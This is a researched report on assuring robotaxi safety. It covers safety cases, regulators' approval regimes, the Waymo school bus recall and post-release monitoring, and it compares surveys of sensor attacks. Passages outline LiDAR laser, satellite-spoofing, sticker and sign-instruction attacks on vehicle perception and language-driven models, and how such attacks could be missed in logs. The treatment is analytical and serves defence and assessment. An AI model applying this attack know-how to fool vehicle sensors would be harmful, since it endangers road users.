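They began with the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 uses and considered nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. For each, they asked what would happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis stops there, but they also listed "safe events", in which the car should obey. A car that refused every instruction would pass any test of rejecting dangerous ones but would be useless. Their main finding is that the same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene, so the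 safety case needs evidence that the car both obeys and refuses correctly in each situation.

The top claim is that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe to use", but only in CARLA and with a camera as the sensor. Even within those limits, the claim has an obvious defeater, since SimLingo completed only 67% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The work is more useful as a template for other safety cases than as an assessment of SimLingo. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, probably the hardest part, for later. A passenger who says "stop here" on a freeway may mean the next exit, and a sign held up by an attacker reaches the model through the camera, not through the passenger's instructions.

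### What Aurora has published

Aurora, a US developer of self-driving lorries, has published its safety case framework as a tree whose top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle drives safely when everything works, stays safe when parts fail, improves as the company learns of problems, copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy organisation.

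This is more than most companies reveal, and it lets outsiders look for missing topics. But as Loba and colleagues point out, the published version gives no evidence for its claims. Outsiders can read that the vehicle should detect pedestrians, but they can't see how often it misses them, the limit Aurora set for that rate, or the doubts its engineers considered and dismissed. They also can't tell whether the evidence comes from the software now on the road.

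In spring 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for driverless lorry trips between Dallas and Houston, and began making them. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the lorries, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained some prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that safety didn't require it. Neither company published its assessment of those parts, so outsiders can't tell which was right.

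### Who decides

| Where | Who judges before release | What the maker must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker itself | Compliance with federal equipment standards | Standards under revision, Cybercab inquiry open in November 2026 |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Audited safety management, a documented safety argument, tests | Rules adopted in 2022, at first for up to 1,500 vehicles per type a year |
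| Great Britain | The government, which authorises vehicles and licenses operators | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in May 2024, full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry for vehicle models, local authorities for robotaxi services | Local permit conditions, later a mandatory national standard | Standard awaiting approval in June 2026 |
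| Countries applying the new UN regulation | An approval authority | Safety management, a safety case, tests, monitoring in use | Adopted in June 2026, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into service in Austin and told the agency that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000 and notes that they have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The agency wants to know how much Tesla's certification depends on its judgment that some standards don't apply to such a car.

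A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that $139 million is at stake. One request concerns a rule that a foot control must operate the service brakes. In another, NHTSA asks whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with rules against disabling required equipment. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla replied after getting an extension to 30 October, but marked the entire public file as confidential. Meanwhile, *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Tesla was aiming to sell the car to the public by the end of the year.

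NHTSA has begun eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing rules apply until it finishes (Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026)). The inquiry won't show whether the Cybercab drives well, because the standards at issue concern equipment. A car could meet all of them and still fail to yield to pedestrians at night. NHTSA deals with driving behaviour separately. In October, for instance, it opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

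In the European Union, an authority examines the evidence before release. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 calls for a structured safety argument, and approval in one member state is valid in the others, although national rules still govern where driverless services may run. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. Under the Act, such a company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, which would be relevant to a case like Cruise's. In June 2025 the government scheduled full implementation for the second half of 2027, with passenger pilots from spring 2026.

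China's planned standard would set safety baselines for different levels of automation and define standard test scenarios. It had reached the approval stage by late June 2026, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), a German-language report from a Chinese news site.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026. One is a regulation for approving vehicles, listed as number 185 by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a global technical regulation with no direct legal force, so each country has to put it into effect through its own rulemaking, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The rules start in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).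 The United States endorsed them, according to the UN official interviewed in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but its endorsement did not replace self-certification.

Both sets of rules depend heavily on the safety case. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely on it, on safety management and on monitoring more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a technology that no fixed set of tests can cover, but it makes the result depend on the assessor. Two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same 3,000 encounters, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Guidance on what counts as adequate evidence was still a draft in spring 2026, with a revised version due in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document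 on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

Approval before release has a clear advantage over self-certification because someone outside the company sees the evidence before passengers get in. But approval does not guarantee safety. Waymo held California permits when its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and an authority with a small staff may struggle to challenge thousands of pages written by the applicant.

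### How safe is safe enough?

Some argue that an autonomous vehicle should go on the road as soon as it is safer than the average human driver. In 2017 Kalra and Groves of RAND used a model to show that releasing cars when they were only 10% safer would usually save more lives over the decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Cars improve with experience on the road, and each year of delay leaves more of the driving to people.

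This reasoning is strong if the 10% is known, but it can't be known beforehand. Estimating a car's death rate to within 10% would take about 35 billion miles if the rate were similar to that of human drivers. A developer that believes its car is 10% safer could easily have one that is 10% more dangerous. The model also assumes that early crashes won't turn the public against the technology, and the end of Cruise's robotaxi service shows that crashes can stop a company.

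A stricter standard compares the vehicle with a good driver. The UN draft required the vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, and Britain's Act sets a similar requirement. This standard is easier to apply to a single event than to a fleet's record, because the crash rate of careful drivers is hard to calculate.

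Koopman objects to relying on any average, because an average can hide who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would have killed 75 people in vehicles and 25 pedestrians over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet kills 15 and 35 over the same distance. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 40%, and pedestrians never agreed to the trade. Koopman also would not let good driving in some situations excuse negligent driving in another. Some supporters of early release would accept the lower total, but that position is hard to defend if the developer could have protected the pedestrians by making the cars drive more slowly at night.

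Loba and colleagues note that slower driving improves physical safety but reduces mobility, and that society has to decide how much of each it wants. Surveys suggest that people want self-driving vehicles to be much safer than human-driven ones; respondents in a 2019 study by Liu, Yang and Xu wanted them to be four to five times as safe. Waymo's published injury rate would meet that standard on surface streets, but no company has driven enough miles to show that its death rate does.

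An assessor can apply one limit to the fleet's overall record and others to particular scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing an unlit street, as Loba and colleagues propose. The fleet in the example would pass the overall limit but fail a scenario limit. The assessor should also ask when the developer set each limit, because a company that chooses its limits after seeing the results can make almost any vehicle pass.

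## Watching the fleet after release: reports, recalls and updates

A safety case covers the software that engineers tested, but a robotaxi fleet may be running a newer version a few weeks later. As long as the cars are in service, the operator therefore has to repeat the same steps for each event: detect it, save the data, report the event if the law requires it, find the cause, change the software, test for side effects, release the update and check that the repair worked.

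Saving the data takes planning because a car's sensors produce far more than it can upload. The car normally keeps a full recording only when something triggers one, such as an impact, a hard stop or a call to remote assistance. A car that passes a school bus without recognising it may not trigger a recording, and may overwrite the data before a complaint arrives.

### What US companies must report

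NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

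The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report every automated-vehicle crash, however slight. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the one-day deadline achieved little because the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA considered 14 public comments in 2026 and left the current version unchanged. Because this version covers fewer crashes, counts from different years are harder to compare. If another driver lightly bumps a robotaxi, for example, the company may no longer have to report it, so its crash count can fall without any change in its driving.

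The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage or injury, or allegedly does. It therefore doesn't require companies to report near misses, closed-lane entries or illegal passes of a school bus unless they result in such an impact. NHTSA can still investigate these events, but it has to learn of them some other way. A planned federal rule might eventually help. According to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA will identify metrics to predict and track the safety of automated vehicles.

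### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the event from media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October.

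Waymo's recall report to NHTSA traces the fault to a software release in August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way. Testing only the new prediction code could easily have missed this, because the mistake arose from the new code's effect on the older feature.

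Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on the same day as the Atlanta incident. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October, and a company committee approved a fix on the 30th. All 3,067 affected cars received the update between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 16 million miles over those eight weeks.

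Meanwhile, Austin's school district was recording violations with cameras on its buses. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, cited 19 of them in an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked whether the company planned a recall. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last car received the update.

A software recall of this kind is mainly a legal record of the defect and the remedy, since no owner has to take a car to a garage. The follow-up rules suit mechanical repairs better. In a letter about another Waymo recall, Ansley, NHTSA's head of recall management, asked for eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. Such reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy. When a company updates its own fleet remotely, that share soon reaches 100%, whether or not the remedy works.

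The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

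### Did the repair fail?

The repair could have reduced the incident rate even though most incidents came after it, because the period after the repair was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 30 in the next 36 school weeks. The weekly rate would have fallen by 62%. If the fleet was also driving twice as far each week, the rate per mile would have fallen by 81%.

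No official per-mile rate of school bus violations appears to be public. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, which works out at roughly 0.8 per million miles. That rate is a poor measure of the risk, because most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus and not every violation leads to a citation.

The early Austin counts suggest that the November update did not solve the problem. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 school weeks up to 20 November, and five more in the next five weeks or so. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven in that second period, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time.

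Waymo, however, says it received no citations between March and early November 2026. At the autumn 2025 rate, it would have received about 40 in the school weeks of that period. If the statement is true, and schools and police were still issuing citations as before, the cars' behaviour must have improved a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the November update fixed part of the problem and later changes fixed more, but outsiders can't confirm this.

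The district complained that five violations occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates. But the update didn't reach every car until 17 November. The cars involved may still have had the old software, so the violations don't necessarily show that the repair failed.

A repair can also fix one cause and leave another untouched. The planner fix could not have prevented the violation in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a stopped car went on to pass a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. When deciding on the recall, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, who set a low standard here. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed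 the update had made its cars better than humans in this situation.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a good guide to the evidence an assessor needs. In it, NHTSA asks Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, the software version running in each incident, what remote assistance did, and video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it. The assessor can use the number of encounters to calculate a violation rate. If cars used to pass one in every 500 stopped buses, it would take about 15,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is at most a tenth of the old one.

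Some of the encounters should come from the buses' own cameras, because a car that fails to recognise a bus won't record the encounter. The assessor should also check for the opposite error, such as cars that stay stopped after the bus has left. The tests should be repeated after every later release, because the original defect came from an update to a different part of the software.

### Choosing early warnings

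Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an update is safe. If an operator first installs it on 230 cars, which together drive 100,000 miles in three days, the expected number of injury crashes at Waymo's published rate is 0.07. So the operator needs leading indicators, which are events that happen often and tend to become more common before crashes do.

If the cars normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, the operator can expect about 100 hard stops over the roughly 100,000 miles driven in those three days. An alarm set to go off above 130 stops would do so by chance about 0.2% of the time, and would detect a 50% increase in the hard-braking rate about 94% of the time. After only 10,000 miles, an alarm with the same false-alarm rate would miss most increases of that size.

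| Indicator | Count it per | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 1,000 miles | Falls if the car stops braking for real hazards |
| Near misses | Encounter with another road user | Leaves out people the software never detected |
| Rule violations | Opportunity, such as a stopped school bus | Leaves out cases where the software didn't know the rule applied |
| Requests for remote assistance | Trip, along with the longest wait | Falls if the car becomes overconfident |

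Engineers often define a near miss by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 12 metres from a cyclist and closing at 8 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The operator should check its chosen definition against past software versions to see whether those with more near misses also had more crashes. It should also set the alarm levels before the release, because a team under pressure to ship can explain away almost any increase.

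No single indicator is enough. A car that smoothly but illegally passes a school bus doesn't brake hard or request remote assistance, so only a count of such violations would have revealed Waymo's defect.

### When to restrict service

While engineers work on a repair, the operator can narrow the operational design domain. Waymo stopped freeway driving after its closed-lane incidents. After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo tightened its weather limits while engineers developed a permanent fix, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

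It did not do the same for school buses. School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance, and the company refused. One safety argument for refusing is that Waymo's own figures imply about three more injury crashes for every million miles that human drivers take over from its cars.

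That argument is much weaker against a narrower restriction. Waymo could have routed its cars away from known bus stops at those hours, or required two staff members to agree before a car that had stopped for a bus could move again. Either would have delayed passengers by a few minutes. A restriction makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, the operator can tell where or when the danger arises, and nobody yet knows whether the repair works, all of which were true in Austin that November.

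### Security flaws and updates

Security flaws go through a similar process, but the first report often comes from an outside researcher. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after an agreed period, often 90 days. The company needs to provide a public contact point, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and have staff who can assess a report quickly. Replacing a LiDAR on thousands of cars takes far longer than 90 days, so the operator may have to rely more on other sensors or restrict service in the meantime.

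UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in the European Union and other places that apply it, but not in the United States. An authority audits the manufacturer's update process and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle has, and check whether an update affects any function that the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. When a remote update fails, the vehicle must go back to the previous version or enter a safe state.

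These rules make it harder to install malicious software and easier to trace which cars have a faulty version. They do much less to ensure that the software drives safely. For example, Waymo's August release could have been installed intact and fully documented and still caused cars to pass stopped school buses.

Safety and security also favour different release speeds. Updating a few cars at a time limits the damage from a bad update. But attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw the update fixes, and AI models make this faster. If they need one day and the rollout takes twelve, as Waymo's did in November 2025, the last cars are exposed for eleven days. For an urgent security patch, an operator can shorten the rollout by changing as little code as possible, or block the attack at its servers first.

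### Would the logs reveal an attack?

Engineers who review an incident usually expect an ordinary error, and many attacks would look like one.

| Attack | What the log might show | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|
| Laser that removes LiDAR points | An object disappears from the LiDAR data but stays in the camera image | A missed detection |
| False satellite signals | Position drifts away from the inertial estimate | Poor reception between tall buildings |
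| Patch or sign with instructions | The pattern or words, if the car saved the image | A recognition error |
| False advice through a hijacked staff account | A valid message | A staff mistake |
| Altered driving software | Possibly nothing, if the attacker also edited the log | A software bug |

In the Austin case of 12 January, the car's log would have contained the same wrong "No" if an intruder had sent it from an assistant's account. Nothing suggests this happened, but ruling it out would require the server's access records. The operator should store these where someone who controls the car or a staff account can't change them.

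Whether investigators can recognize an attack on a sensor depends largely on what data the car saves. Most LiDARs discard the full waveform, which could help reveal a laser attack. If the car keeps only its object list, investigators can't compare the LiDAR points with the camera image. They might blame the neural network and retrain it, which would do little against laser attacks.

An operator can also compare records from cars that passed the same place. Suppose its fleet has 1,000 unexplained stops a week, spread evenly over 50,000 stretches of road. Three stops on the same stretch in one week would happen by chance somewhere in the network only about once every 15 weeks, so such a cluster is worth investigating on site. The cause may be accidental, such as a shop window that reflects LiDAR pulses, but the operator would still want to know about it. This method won't catch an attacker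 who attacks once and leaves.

Little public evidence shows how well robotaxi operators recognise attacks in their logs. An assessor can test this by having a separate team stage attacks on a closed course and mix the recordings with those of ordinary incidents, without telling the operator's reviewers. If the reviewers classify most of the attacks as perception errors, the operator's statement that nobody has attacked its fleet is very weak evidence.

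## How far published surveys agree on the open problems

An assessor can't test a vehicle against every weakness in the research literature. Surveys save time because they summarize dozens or hundreds of papers and list the problems that remain. If several surveys list the same problem, that seems to be good evidence that it is still open, but the evidence is weaker if the surveys cover the same papers or list the problem only because few people have studied it.

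### Ten surveys and one rule

This section compares ten surveys from 2019 to 2026. Earlier sections mention seven of them, and the other three are general lists of problems. *A Review on Safety Failures, Security Attacks, and Available Countermeasures* (Cui, Liew and colleagues, 2019) is an early survey that treats accidents and attacks together. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Giannaros, Karras and colleagues, 2023) covers similar ground and adds blockchain and cars that respond to passengers' emotions. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviews attacks on a car's AI components that could plausibly affect the whole vehicle. Shen also led the FusionRipper work on satellite positioning.

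| Survey | Scope | Papers and years | Main problems its authors raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2019 | Failures and attacks, including vehicle communications | No count or search method | In-vehicle security, links to smart cities, consistency of safety and security measures, mixed traffic, missing standards |
| Shen and colleagues, 2022 | Attacks on AI components, and defences | 53 papers, nearly all 2017–2021 | Vehicle-level evaluation, defences, network and software attacks, prediction and planning, privacy and availability, shared code |
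| Giannaros and colleagues, 2023 | Attacks, safety, blockchain | Broad narrative review | Vehicle communications, safety with security, mixed traffic, the CAN bus, new attack methods, standards, weaknesses of machine learning |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, 2024 | Attacks on neural networks that make a whole vehicle fail | 21 papers, chosen from 1,125 | Few attacks tested on a whole vehicle |
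| Ullrich and colleagues, 2024 | AI safety assurance in research, standards and regulation | Chosen by expert knowledge and targeted search | Assurance of learned systems, standards that deal with data, differing national rules |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | ISO 21448 | 51 papers, 2018–2023 | Finding unknown dangerous situations |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones | 121 papers, 2015–2025 | Tests with sensor fusion, realistic conditions, attacks that combine sensors or modules |
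| Khan and colleagues, 2026 | Attacks on perception | 48 papers, 2019–2025 | Attacks on fusion, gradual degradation, real-world tests |
| Lounis, 2026 | Vehicle security, from door locks to driving software | Broad review | Fragmented research, often confined to one subsystem |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026 | Differences between simulation and reality | 235 studies | Paired tests, safety outcomes, public code and data |

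A survey counts towards a category below if it presents the problem as a gap, a challenge or future work, or if its own figures show that few researchers have tackled it. A survey that only discusses the subject doesn't count. The comparison uses every item in the five general lists, by Cui, Shen, Giannaros, Zhang, Khan and their colleagues. The other five surveys mostly make one or two main points, so it uses only those. A survey's absence from a category doesn't mean that it calls the problem solved. The review by Patel and colleagues, for example, isn't about attacks on sensor fusion.

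| Problem | Surveys that call it open | Close, but not counted | Count out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-level evaluation | Shen, Zhang, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Lambertenghi | Lounis | 4 |
| Real-world tests | Zhang, Khan, Lambertenghi | – | 3 |
| Sensor fusion | Shen, Zhang, Khan | – | 3 |
| Defences against adaptive attackers | Shen, Zhang, Khan | Giannaros | 3 |
| Safety joined with security | Cui, Giannaros | – | 2 |
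| Assurance of learned components | Ullrich | Shen, Giannaros | 1 |
| Unknown scenarios | Patel | Ullrich | 1 |
| Standards | Cui, Giannaros, Ullrich | – | 3 |
| Shared benchmarks, tools and code | Shen, Khan, Lambertenghi | – | 3 |
| End-to-end models | None | – | 0 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Giannaros and colleagues want defenders to predict new kinds of attack, but they don't ask whether a defence survives an attacker who has studied it. They also want better protection for machine learning, which is different from showing that a learned component is safe enough.

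### Two groups of surveys

No problem appears in more than four of the ten surveys, or five if near matches count. The general lists also split into two groups with no category in common. Cui and Giannaros both list standards and the combination of safety with security. Shen, Zhang and Khan all list sensor fusion and adaptive attackers.

A simple way to measure this is to divide the number of categories that two surveys share by the number that either of them names:

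J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Cui and Giannaros score 1. Any two of Shen, Zhang and Khan score 3/5, or 0.6. Every pair from different groups scores 0.

The surveys are split, but the choice of categories makes the split look larger than it is. A category for attacks through networks would include Cui, Giannaros, and Shen and colleagues. Cui and Giannaros both worry about in-vehicle wiring and messages between vehicles. Shen and colleagues found that only 6 of the 54 attack entries in their survey used malware, tampered training data or other routes inside the system, and they named map updates and the remote operator's link as channels that deserved study. Adding this category raises the score for Shen and Cui from 0 to 1/7, which is still low.

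The groups probably differ because their authors approached the subject differently. Cui and Giannaros treat the car largely as a computer network, so they look for missing encryption, authentication and rules. Shen, Zhang and Khan mainly review experiments in which someone fooled a sensor or a neural network, so they notice what those experiments left out. An assessor who read surveys from only one group would get a list of checks skewed toward that group's concerns.

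### What Khan and colleagues found missing

Khan and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of the gaps in research on perception attacks. They kept 48 of 124 candidate papers, of which 17 cover attacks on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on sensor fusion. They sorted the attacks into 20 methods.

Their main complaint is about the seven papers on sensor fusion. In three of them, researchers attacked only one kind of sensor and relied on its errors to mislead the combined result. In the other four, they manipulated more than one kind. Since robotaxis normally combine sensors, researchers have done the least work on the arrangement that matters most for these vehicles.

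Khan and colleagues also found no study of an attack that slowly degrades perception, such as malware that alters a LiDAR's calibration a little at a time. If the error grew by 0.01 degrees a week, it would reach about half a degree in a year and misplace an object 50 metres away by 45 cm. A check that compared each day's calibration with the previous day's would probably never detect the drift.

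The claim that nobody has studied gradual attacks is true only for slow changes like this. FusionRipper, an attack described in one of the 48 papers, can take up to two minutes to build up a position error, and Zhang and colleagues note that satellite spoofing often starts with small errors to avoid detection.

Only 15 of the 48 papers included real-world tests, and even fewer tested in varied weather and light. Most relied on simulators or a few public datasets of recorded drives.

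Khan and colleagues suggest four causes for these gaps:

- Attacking several sensors at once is much harder than attacking one. Researchers have to synchronise their equipment, and they can rarely see how a commercial car combines its data.
- Many researchers assume that fusion provides security because it provides redundancy. They demonstrate an attack on one sensor and recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it.
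- Simulators built for developing cars don't model attacks well. A realistic LiDAR attack needs the timing of pulses, the spread of the beam and the sensor's internal processing.
- Few teams know enough about signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering to combine the attacks.

These causes are plausible, but Khan and colleagues didn't measure their effects. The cost of experiments probably matters most. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at about $250,000, excluding the test track. The assumption about fusion should be the easiest to correct, because reviewers can ask authors who recommend fusion to test it.

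The figures on defences in Khan and colleagues' survey are inconsistent. They report that 36 papers, about 75% of those surveyed, offer no defence or only a narrow one, and that 16 introduce defences designed for several sensors. These groups should not overlap, yet they add up to 52 papers, more than the total of about 48 that the percentage implies. The figure of 16 comes from a column recording which papers propose fusion as a defence, so it gives little indication of how many tested one.

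Their demonstration of an attack on sensor fusion is also weaker than their conclusions suggest. They pasted a photograph of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene and added matching LiDAR points. The software detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. But the detector, PointPillars, was designed for LiDAR data alone, and they report no run in which they altered only one sensor's data, so the false LiDAR points might have caused the detection without the photograph. They show one representative scene and give no success rate.

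A physical attacker would also have to get an infrared image past the camera's filter and align it with the false LiDAR points to within 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a car moves up to half a metre in that time. Khan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and claim only that fusion is vulnerable if an attacker can produce such signals.

### Is fusion a defence or a weakness?

Cui and colleagues list sensor fusion as a remedy for broken sensors and for some attacks on radar and LiDAR. Khan and colleagues call fusion an attack surface and criticise an earlier survey for treating it mainly as protection. Zhang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which fusion makes a system more robust to attacks on a single sensor, but warn that an attacker can adapt.

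These positions can be reconciled, because fusion protects better against attackers who ignore it than against those who plan for it. How often attackers who plan for it would succeed can't be determined from published work, because researchers who try to defeat fusion and fail have less to publish. Seven papers on attacks against fusion show that such attacks are possible, but not how many attempts failed. A survey of failed attempts would be very useful to an assessor, but nobody seems to have published one.

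### How far to trust a simulator

Shen and colleagues judged the limits of simulation tolerable. They reported that attack results in a modern simulator correlated strongly with physical results, and they built their evaluation platform, PASS, mainly around simulation. Khan and colleagues, however, argue that simulators can't fully reproduce how well a patch or laser attack works outdoors.

Simulation and physical testing can suit different attacks. Shen and colleagues demonstrated PASS on stickers that hide stop signs, which a simulator can represent quite well by changing the picture on the sign. Simulating a laser that overloads a camera's pixels or a LiDAR's receiver requires a model of the hardware, and manufacturers seldom publish enough detail to build one. An assessor could accept simulation for comparing sticker attacks at different speeds but require a physical test for lasers.

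PASS also showed why vehicle-level tests matter. Across 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the sign detector's results often contradicted those of the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues also cite an estimate that fooling a camera's detector in even 98% of frames may not be enough to affect tracking. For example, if a tracker drops an object only after the detector misses it for 60 frames in a row, and frames are independent, the attack would last long enough in only 30% of attempts (0.98⁶⁰).

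### Does blockchain help?

Only Giannaros and colleagues give a large role to blockchain, a record shared by many computers and designed so that no single party can quietly change old entries. They review proposals for using it to store vehicle data, secure messages, protect privacy, investigate accidents and track which vehicles are trustworthy. They also warn that some designs use a lot of energy and that the technology may change much faster than the cars.

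Cui, Shen and Zhang do not include blockchain in their lists of defences. There is a strong case against using it for decisions a car must make while driving. Ethereum, which several of the proposals use, adds a block about every 12 seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels more than 130 metres in that time. A blockchain also doesn't verify that an entry was true when someone wrote it, so if a laser had already removed a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the car would record an empty road.

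Accident records are a better use for a blockchain, because the operator, the insurer and the police may not trust one another. But it would be simpler for the operator to send signed copies of its logs to an independent body, and Giannaros and colleagues do not show that a blockchain would work better for a robotaxi fleet.

### How urgent are sensor attacks?

Giannaros and colleagues warn that attackers can often use simple equipment, such as a laser pointer or a radio transmitter. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious because many attacks work only at close range or require knowledge an outsider would not have. Khan and colleagues call the lack of research on fusion attacks alarming.

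Opinion on whether adversarial images threaten autonomous vehicles has changed more than once. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper claiming there was no need to worry about such images fooling object detection. Within a year, two teams had demonstrated physical attacks. Wang and colleagues later tried published sticker attacks on four commercial cars and found that nearly all the attacks failed.

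None of these surveys includes evidence from malicious attacks on driverless fleets, because no confirmed case is public. Khan and colleagues introduce their subject with 617 crashes reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but offer no evidence that an attack caused any of them. For now, an operator has more reason to fix a known flaw in its servers than to defend against an infrared projector. That could change quickly if someone sold a working, ready-made device for attacking LiDAR.

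### Are the surveys independent?

Where the surveys by Cui and Giannaros agree, they should count as one source, because they list three of the same open problems in the same order with very similar reasoning. These problems are secure communications, consistency between safety and security, and mixed traffic. Both surveys illustrate the problem of secure communications with an attack that spreads from an electric car through charging equipment to the power grid. Counted this way, one source lists consistency between safety and security as an open problem, and two list standards.

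Zhang's and Khan's surveys also cite many of the same papers. At least 13 of Khan's 48 papers are in Zhang's reference list, and matching the rest by author and subject suggests the true number is about 30. Three of the seven fusion papers in Khan's survey had already appeared in Shen's. All three surveys find little work on fusion, but their counts partly cover the same few papers.

Many of the surveys' authors also know one another's work first-hand. Mao and Pajic, who co-wrote Zhang's survey, helped write the 2022 paper on attacking camera and LiDAR fusion that both later surveys discuss. Wang and Sato, who co-wrote Shen's survey, later led the traffic-sign tests on commercial cars and the LiDAR tests at 60 km/h. People who have run these attacks are well placed to see what is missing, but may overrate the importance of their own speciality.

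Surveys can misclassify the earlier work they cite. Khan and colleagues group Shen's survey with work on security "across robotic platforms", although it deals only with driving. This makes the earlier literature look less complete than it was.

The call for vehicle-level evaluation has the best independent support, because researchers using different methods made the same complaint. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found few such tests in their search, and Lambertenghi and colleagues found few safety outcomes in research on simulator accuracy, a largely different field. Shen and colleagues found vehicle-level tests in 16 of 63 entries, or 25%, compared with 100% in a survey of drone security and 94% in one of speech recognition, though these percentages measure different things.

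### Unsolved or just unstudied?

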